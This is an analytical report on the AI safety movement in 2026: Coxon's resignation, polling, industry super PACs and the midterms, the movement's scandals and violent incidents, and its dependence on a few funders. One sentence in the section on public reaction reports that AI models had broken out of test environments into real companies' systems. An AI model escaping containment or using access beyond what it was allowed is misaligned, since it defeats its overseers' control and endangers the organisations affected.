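On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving both Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but felt locked in a race. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

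Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, writing "Jacob is correct here" and putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, broadly backed Coxon's account.

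Several people more senior than Coxon had quit with similar warnings since 2023, but none had reached nearly as many readers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

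Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Polls showed opposition to data centers becoming a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centers would raise their electricity bills. The public was already angry at the industry when Coxon warned that it might kill everyone. AI models had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems, which made the warning easier to believe. Well before Coxon resigned, jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) had described AI as rising in salience faster than any other issue.

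Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views of Coxon's post don't show whether he is right or how many readers he persuaded.

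Polling is better evidence of concern. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that the salience of AI rose more in one week that September than in the whole previous year. The Quinnipiac poll found at the end of the month that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The difference between that figure and the Seismic Foundation's 36% does not show that concern doubled, because the two surveys asked different questions of different populations.

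Public attention had not collapsed by mid-October. A new federal group called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risk and asked the defense official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. If Peters and Hogwood's finding holds, groups like this were likely to form at that time. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate nominee Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

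Britain's response looked more like Downs's third stage. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and copyright law forbade the training. Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A government that argues this way can agree with a frightened public while doing almost nothing.

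### The opposition and its money

The largest opposition group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates unfriendly to the industry and supported friendly ones in both parties.

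An offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation. It is a nonprofit and need not disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A third group, Innovation Council Action, appeared in March 2026 under a former White House deputy chief of staff and claimed another $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group in federal and state records. The group's YouTube video had 15 views. Announced budgets may frighten rivals even if the groups never spend the money.

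These groups also had less of an advantage than the early headlines suggested. The nonprofit arm of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic contributed $20 million of that, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

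Money also supports online arguments against AI safety, though it is hard to say how much. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or people close to them. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

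Johnston acknowledges that some prolific critics had no known tie to the industry, that a few were left-wingers who think safety fears are industry hype, and that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. Johnston's method, searching for attacks on AI safety, can identify the accounts that make them but can't show whether anyone coordinated the attacks. Critics who had never met would also have started posting at the same time, because they were all answering the same viral thread. The analysis does establish that people with a financial interest in light regulation helped to spread the backlash.

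### The November elections

The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in the November 2026 elections, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some accounts describe the elections as a heavy defeat for AI money, but about $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, according to figures in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Three of the cryptocurrency groups' losses cost $58.6 million.

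AI groups on both sides spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina, the industry's side spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races also lost. This is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and Republicans were losing for many reasons. The clearest votes on the industry were on data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

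The industry had mostly avoided a direct test by then. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their one major contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

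In that race, the industry showed that it would make a legislator who had written a safety law fight for his career. That may discourage the next legislator, even though the winner held similar views. Yet Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* had observed that becoming the industry's first target helped Bores stand out in a crowded field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

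### The opponents' case

Opponents argue that public alarm is less spontaneous than it looks. They say a few very rich donors pay for the research, the campaign groups and some of the journalism, and that politicians mistake the result for independent agreement. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, called this "propaganda money", a charge that Fortune (2025) links largely to effective altruists. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* says that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic has deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

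More than five-sixths of the $43 billion has only been promised, and the report itself describes the money as going to left-of-center causes as well as to AI regulation, so the total isn't a budget for AI safety. The blog Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's story about the figures deceptive. The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* notes that Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors, whereas safety groups often pass money through nonprofits that don't have to disclose theirs. This is hard to defend for campaigners who want AI companies to be open about their risks.

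Another objection concerns who would do the regulating. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks proposals to place outside evaluators inside the labs. It compares them to the disinformation experts who advised social media companies, describing both groups as officially neutral but politically one-sided and close to government. Much of its evidence is about the past opinions of individual staff members, which can't show that their tests of AI models are wrong. But if evaluators could delay a product, it is reasonable to ask who would appoint them and who could overrule them.

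The opponents also say that existing liability law is enough, that new rules would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a slower America would lose to China. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, accuses the "doomers" of disregarding the possibility of losing to China. The liability argument works for ordinary accidents, but a court can't compensate anyone after human extinction. The China argument is the strongest of the three, because it holds even if the safety movement is right about the danger. Coxon answered that countries had to cooperate, but neither he nor the movement can bring that about alone.

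### How far this is from repression

Leading the Future is better described as a "countermovement", the sociologists' term for people who organize against a movement, than as a source of repression. Tilly defined repression as any action by another group that makes collective action harder for a challenger. That definition covers attack advertisements and hostile posts, but also most of democratic politics. The Republic of New Africa, whose collapse Davenport studied, faced police raids, arrests and informants. Leading the Future has hired consultants and bought airtime, and its opponents have spent comparable sums doing the same.

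The government's opposition comes closer to repression. An official who ridicules effective altruism has not stopped anyone from meeting, publishing or raising money. Tax investigations of safety nonprofits, or a rule barring their former staff from federal jobs, would be repression in the narrower sense and would probably do much more damage.

Verbal attacks could still harm the movement as Davenport describes, by making members distrust one another. Many campaigners already suspect that the labs use safety researchers as cover. When opponents say that METR serves Anthropic, or that Anthropic pays for safety campaigns to hold back its competitors, they repeat a suspicion that part of the movement shares.

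## Scandal and violence

A scandal can hurt a movement in at least four ways, each of which leaves different evidence. The movement can lose money, leading to canceled grants and layoffs. Recruits can stay away, so applications and staff numbers fall. Allies can distance themselves by withdrawing from joint statements or playing down old connections. Opponents can gain an argument that they still use years later, after funding and recruitment have recovered.

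The AI safety movement had four serious scandals between November 2022 and April 2026. A major donor turned out to be a fraudster, and OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove the company's chief executive. Later, a co-founder of a protest group allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff, and a young man who had posted on activists' forums allegedly firebombed the chief executive's home.

### The collapse of FTX

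Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. AI safety was one of its main causes, along with preventing pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

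Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some of the payments it made before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million. In 2023, FTX's new managers went to court to get records of the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of effective altruism's central organizations, agreed to pay back about $27 million.

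The largest sum connecting FTX to AI safety was the $500 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues invested in Anthropic in 2022. Because they had bought shares, Anthropic didn't have to return the money. The bankruptcy managers instead sold the stake to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

FTX's collapse did limited financial damage to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor (since renamed Coefficient Giving), invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money, though it also became choosier about new grants. This help left the movement more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

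Effective altruists lost some confidence in their own movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed them in December 2022 and found that satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to a point on a ten-point scale. Nearly a third of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the community's public figures or leaders. The survey probably understates the loss of confidence, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to fill it in.

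In Rethink Priorities' stricter tests of awareness, which excluded people who only thought they recognized the name, the share of Americans who knew what effective altruism was fell in the low single digits. Few members of the wider public therefore had an opinion of it that could change, and a national poll could hardly have detected a fall in its reputation. The people whose opinion mattered were journalists, officials and students at a few universities, and there is much less data on them.

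AI safety itself did well in the following year. The British and American governments took up its concerns, so allies did not distance themselves, and its workforce was larger by 2025 than in 2022. The scandal may still have done harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the resulting interest in AI could have hidden a large loss of recruits. The movement might have grown faster if Bankman-Fried had been honest or had never been involved.

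Effective altruism recovered more slowly. Effective Ventures began to break itself up, and the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that participation in its programs fell in 2023 and 2024 and grew again in 2025. Some old associates avoided the name, including Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who told an interviewer in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. By 2026 effective altruism had regained members and still had money, but it had few political allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official as saying of Washington that "on the left they think EAs are the devil."

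That hostility can extend to AI safety because the two movements share donors and conference speakers and, according to Transformer, are very hard to separate in the public's mind. Some of the hostility would exist even if FTX had stayed solvent, because critics on the left also object to the movement's billionaires and critics on the right object to its support for regulation.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

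On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a company controlled by a nonprofit board, whose legal duty was to the charity's mission and not to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. The crisis involved no crime, and the movement lost no grants because of it.

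Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that "doomers" had tried to wreck a successful company. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

The evidence for that account is weak. The other two votes came from Sutskever, who soon said he regretted his part, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive who stayed on the board. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision. The directors gave almost no explanation at the time, so their critics could attribute a motive to them. Toner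 did not describe the board's complaints in detail until May 2024, when she said Altman had repeatedly withheld information.

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the company was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Their revolt therefore doesn't prove that they rejected caution, though some people take it that way.

The crisis harmed the movement mainly by reducing its influence inside OpenAI and giving its opponents a story to use against it. It also showed that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive had little force when staff and investors could threaten to take the company's work elsewhere. But the movement could use the story too. Transformer reported that a sign at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID," turning the board's phrase from more than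 two years earlier into a complaint about the companies.

### The threat to OpenAI's staff

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after falling out with PauseAI. They wanted to break the law peacefully, for example by blocking the doors of AI companies, but PauseAI's American leaders did not allow it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

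KQED described Stop AI as mostly a small group of people who had once lived together in a house in Oakland. On a Saturday in February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed, members chained shut the doors of its headquarters and sat down in front of them. A jury later convicted one of them, a retired computer science teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and other offenses, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*.

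Stop AI said in a statement on November 22, 2025, that Kirchner had assaulted a colleague who would not give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence in terms that made the colleague fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and contacted the police. On November 21, its members found his home unlocked and empty and warned the companies. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that day.

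Kirchner had helped to found a campaign group, so his tie to it is clear, but his intentions are much less so. OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of an active threat. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest for missing a court hearing in the trespassing case. KQED reported that the authorities believed the threats had come from him. He was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group.

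Stop AI deserves some credit for reporting its own co-founder before anyone had been hurt at an AI company. Its public statement was less careful. It ended by telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and declaring, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this badly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared Kirchner might come after them.

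### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. About an hour and a half later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. An FBI agent's affidavit in Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) alleges that he was responsible for the fire, struck the building's glass doors with a chair, and told guards he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

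Officers found him carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. One part was about "our impending extinction." In another, according to the affidavit, he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. The motive in the document is close to the movement's central fear, though the affidavit names no campaign group.

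Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A court has yet to decide whether the prosecution's account is right or how much responsibility he bears.

His known ties to the groups were slight. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says none explicitly called for violence, moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, and he had no role in the group and attended no events. In December 2025 he wrote on the server that it was "time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop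 AI says he stopped posting after moderators firmly told him it would.

Most of this information comes from the groups themselves, which had strong reason to play down the connection. PauseAI's account is more credible because it disclosed the number of messages and the warning, and admitted that a moderator had begun to delete the posts before colleagues realized that investigators might need them. But PauseAI's description of him as "a lone individual" was premature. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that two months later, police were trying to identify a woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and nothing in the report ties her to a campaign group.

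The main organizations condemned the attack quickly. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. But Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the attack or offering to pay bail, and compared this with the admiration for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive. Such comments are a poor measure of public opinion, but they suggest that some people hated AI executives without sharing the movement's fears or its rules about violence.

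### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, made the argument more carefully, telling Goldman that Elmore never advocated violence but that constant warnings of imminent extinction could radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had drawn a similar lesson from Kirchner's case.

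Violence is a risk even if very few listeners are dangerous. If ten million people hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, and one in a million concludes that killing executives would be self-defense, ten people are a threat. The movement can't remove this risk by pointing out that its leaders reject violence.

Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that the theory would predict. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because a short deadline makes slow political work look useless. Climate campaigners usually describe damage that builds up over decades, whereas Kaufmyn told KQED that Stop AI saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

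PauseAI argues that peaceful organizations make violence less likely because they give frightened people something else to do and someone to urge restraint. Neither case gives this argument much support, since Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered peaceful activism and Kirchner had helped to run one. But anyone these groups talked out of violence would not appear in the news, so these two cases can't show how often the groups succeed. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism directed at technology, thinks that ignoring people's concerns can make them resentful and push some toward violence, and that it would be wrong to blame violent acts on the mere existence of campaign groups.

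Scandal and violence around the AI safety movement have no bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it, even though a few may react violently. Campaigners can warn them that the risk is high without giving a date they can't defend or suggesting that a few named people are the only obstacle to humanity's safety.

### Did support for the movement fall?

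A good test of the damage would compare answers to the same poll question just before and just after the attack. Evidence from the following months is less direct, but it suggests little lasting damage. Alex Bores and Micah Lasher both campaigned on AI safety when they competed in New York in June, which they probably would not have done if the cause had become an embarrassment. In September, senators from both parties took Jacob Coxon's warning seriously.

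The Stop AI incident had even less visible effect on the wider movement, but it nearly ruined Stop AI, which lost both founders within months. Davenport counts such a loss as a sign of demobilization. Still, in April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders and was organizing protests.

Nobody died in either incident, and this probably limited the reaction. Public opinion after a murder could be very different.

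### What spreads blame and what contains it

Critics often use one name for many groups. Super PACs call the whole AI safety community "doomers," a label that covers an Anthropic researcher, a Washington lawyer and a man with a firebomb. The groups' similar names make them easier to confuse. Goldman's article presented PauseAI and Stop AI together even though one had expelled the founders of the other. Few readers would know that PauseAI US is separate from the global PauseAI, whose server Moreno-Gama had joined.

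Shared donors link organizations in ways that anyone can trace. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, and its logo appears beside those of trade unions on the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. If a PauseAI employee committed a serious crime, reporters could quickly trace the group's funding to the institute, and the unions might leave the alliance. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's main donors, were also early investors in Anthropic, so a scandal at the company could damage nonprofits that have never worked with it.

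Shared leaders do the same damage more directly, because the public can reasonably ask what they knew. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had advised the FTX Future Fund. Nick Beckstead ran the fund while sitting on the board of Effective Ventures, one of its grantees. These overlaps made it hard for effective altruists to treat Bankman-Fried as merely a donor who had deceived them.

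A rule limits blame best if the group adopted it before needing it. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law, and rejects protest signs that show blood. It had also refused to work with Stop AI since that group's founding, so its denial in November 2025 did not look invented for the occasion. But such strict rules will put off some of the angry people a mass movement needs, and those the group expels can start another with looser rules.

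Dismissing an employee protects the employer more than the movement. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that AI development should be shut down. He went on to run other organizations that warn the public about AI, so critics who see AI safety as a single movement can still hold it responsible for what he said.

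### Could one more scandal end the movement?

The movement's survival of all four scandals is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. If the scandals had been independent and equally dangerous, a movement with a 53% chance of being destroyed by each one would still survive all four about 5% of the time, so the record alone cannot rule out a risk that high. People also tend to study movements that still exist, which can make survival look more likely than it is.

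A better reason for confidence is that each scandal harmed the movement in a different way. FTX's collapse took away money, but another donor replaced some of it. The OpenAI crisis reduced the movement's influence at one company while governments were becoming more interested in AI safety. The violent incidents embarrassed campaigners, who supply little of the movement's money and few of its researchers. To end the movement, a scandal would probably have to deprive it of money, recruits and allies at the same time, for at least two years.

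The movement could decline if its main remaining donor committed fraud, especially if the leaders of several grantees had known about it. A murder by an employee of a well-connected group could have the same effect if officials responded by investigating the group's funders and its partners' staff. Frightened donors and employers might then do more damage than the government. In either case, safety research would probably continue at companies and universities, but fewer people outside them would be free to say that the companies should stop.

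## Dependence on a few funders

Outside the AI companies, the AI safety movement is funded mainly by a few very rich donors. FTX's collapse removed one of them within days. Donors can also influence the movement while they continue to fund it, because groups that need another grant may avoid work the donor dislikes. This worry has grown since November 2026, when Anthropic, one of the companies the movement is supposed to watch, went public and its founders and employees became potentially the movement's richest donors.

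### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. Most of the money it spends comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given more than $8 billion since 2014, including grants for global health and animal welfare. Coefficient's public database lists 226 grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, from the two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks.

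The other donors are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, directed a little over $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million to 89 organizations that year, including roughly $29 million for work on AI. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million.

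The 2026 column below is less reliable. The Longview figure is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is based on the assumption that about a quarter of the foundation's planned $1 billion in grants will go to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
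| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Smaller funds together | about $30 million | about $60 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025. In January of that year, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated Good Ventures' share at just over half. The two estimates cover different periods and probably count different things. The $400 million figure for Coefficient may be too high, because one of its two funds also pays for work on risks other than AI, or too low, because the database omits grants that Coefficient doesn't publish. Coefficient's technical AI safety team, whose grants are easier to classify, gave more than $140 million in 2025.

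The table also leaves out government grants, the labs' own safety research, and the Future of Life Institute, which received $665 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Some money appears twice, because one fund sometimes gives through another. Even with generous corrections for these gaps and overlaps, Coefficient would remain several times larger than any other private donor.

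### The effective number of funders

A list of ten funders says little if one of them pays for nearly everything. A better measure is the effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four funders each give a quarter of the money, N is 4. If one gives almost all of it, N is close to 1, no matter how many others give small amounts. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

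Suppose a movement has six funders, who provide 60, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent of its income. The squares of these shares add up to 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 3 × 0.0025, or 0.40, so N is 1/0.40, or 2.5. The movement's funding is about as concentrated as if it had two or three equal funders. If the largest funder halves its gift, the movement loses 30% of its income.

AI safety funding was more concentrated than that in 2025. The figures in the table give an effective number of about 1.8 funders, or 2.4 if only $250 million of Coefficient's money was for AI safety. If Coefficient had halved its $400 million, the other funders in the table, which together gave about $155 million, would have had to more than double their giving to replace the lost $200 million. The 2026 forecasts imply some improvement, to an effective number of about 2.7.

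Individual organizations can depend on one funder even more than the movement as a whole does. Todd estimated that many of them got around 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. If one other donor supplies the rest, such an organization has an effective number of funders of about 1.5, and a single program officer's decision could close it.

The formula assumes that funders are independent, but these are linked through Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (later renamed Macroscopic) among the investors. Funders connected to those four supplied about 85% of the 2025 total. Most of that year's grants must have come from older wealth, since Anthropic's shares were still hard to sell. But as the shares become easier to sell and make up more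 of these donors' wealth, a fall in Anthropic's share price could cut several funders' budgets at once.

### What patrons have done to other movements

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in the 1970s that patrons make movements possible. They thought grievances are always plentiful and so can't explain why a movement appears when it does, while money, staff and organization vary much more. These resources often come from what they called conscience constituents, people who support a cause without expecting to gain from its success. Jack Walker's 1983 survey of interest groups in Washington supports their argument, since almost nine in ten of the citizen groups had received outside money to get started. But the survey could include only groups that still existed, so it can't show how many well-funded ones failed.

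Coefficient's recent history also fits this account. As its technical safety team roughly tripled in size, its yearly grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, and Julian Hazell, who works there, wrote that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If this funder's assessment of its own grants is right, good projects went unfunded the year before because nobody had time to read the applications.

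In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert published a study of foundation grants to the Black civil rights movement between 1953 and 1980. Foundations gave little before the sit-ins and marches of the early 1960s and far more afterward, so their grants had not created the protests. They favored moderate groups with professional staff, such as the NAACP's legal defense fund, over groups that organized disruption, a pattern Jenkins and Eckert called channeling. The professionals did useful work, including suing to enforce the new civil rights laws, but they couldn't organize mass protests as the older groups had. Channeling was one of several causes of the movement's decline, though Jenkins and Eckert did not think foundations had set out to destroy the movement.

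Jenkins and Abigail Halcli later found that American foundations gave $88 million to social movements of all kinds in 1990, only 1.1% of their total giving. A funder can therefore steer a movement with a small share of its giving if the movement has few other sources of money.

Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a funder changed what the NAACP worked on. In the 1910s and early 1920s, the NAACP mainly fought lynching and mob violence. The Garland Fund, a foundation started in 1922 with a young heir's unwanted inheritance, was more interested in education and labor. According to Francis, the NAACP moved its agenda toward fighting school segregation because it needed money, a process she calls movement capture. In 1930 the fund promised $100,000 for a legal campaign, but it paid only about a fifth of that amount after losing much of its wealth in the Depression.

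Francis's case has two weak points. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the 1920s, also sat on the Garland Fund's board, so the NAACP and the fund influenced each other. The NAACP also kept lobbying Congress for a federal law against lynching in the 1930s. The campaign that resulted led eventually to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but this good result doesn't refute Francis, because it doesn't show that Black communities facing mob violence would have chosen the same priority.

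The foundations that Jenkins and Eckert studied began funding the civil rights movement after its protests had started, whereas Coefficient and its predecessors were funding AI safety research years before anyone protested outside an AI lab. Early funders don't need to steer a movement away from disruptive protest if they can decide which organizations exist.

There is some evidence of channeling since then. Todd noted that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be conscious, and organizations from the "rationalist" community that produced MIRI and the forum LessWrong. American law adds to the effect, because a private foundation can't fund election campaigns and faces tight limits on paying for lobbying. Even a foundation that wanted to support campaigners would find it easier to fund research.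 Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because those donors can fund things Good Ventures can't.

None of this is capture in Francis's sense, which requires an organization to change its own priorities for a grant. The closest evidence comes from an adviser to wealthy donors, who recalls strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" The adviser works across several causes and didn't say that any of these groups worked on AI. Every organization with a large funder probably holds such meetings, but they would matter if groups regularly dropped the projects they otherwise thought were their best because of the answer.

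By the spring of 2026, some advocates were complaining that research groups had plenty of money while lobbying groups had too little. The gap has since narrowed, partly because Anthropic gave money to Public First, but taking money from an AI company creates another problem.

### Anthropic's debut and the new donors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the third week of November 2026. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the offering price was $83, trading opened at $111.50, and the stock closed that Friday at $88.30. With about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, the company was worth $1.1 trillion at the offering price and $1.5 trillion, the record figure reported in headlines, at the opening price.

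Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge would have been worth about $150 billion when trading opened and $119 billion at that Friday's close. That $31 billion drop is nearly four times what Coefficient has ever given to all causes. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the pledge was worth $37.8 billion, apparently the source of the Bull Moose Project's figure for money the network had "pledged."

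Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, told Pollard that he saw a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to fight extreme poverty. Animal charities also expect a share, and at least one co-founder planned to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children. But even 5% of the founders' pledge, spread over ten years, would give AI safety $560 million a year at the offering price, more than Coefficient gave in 2025.

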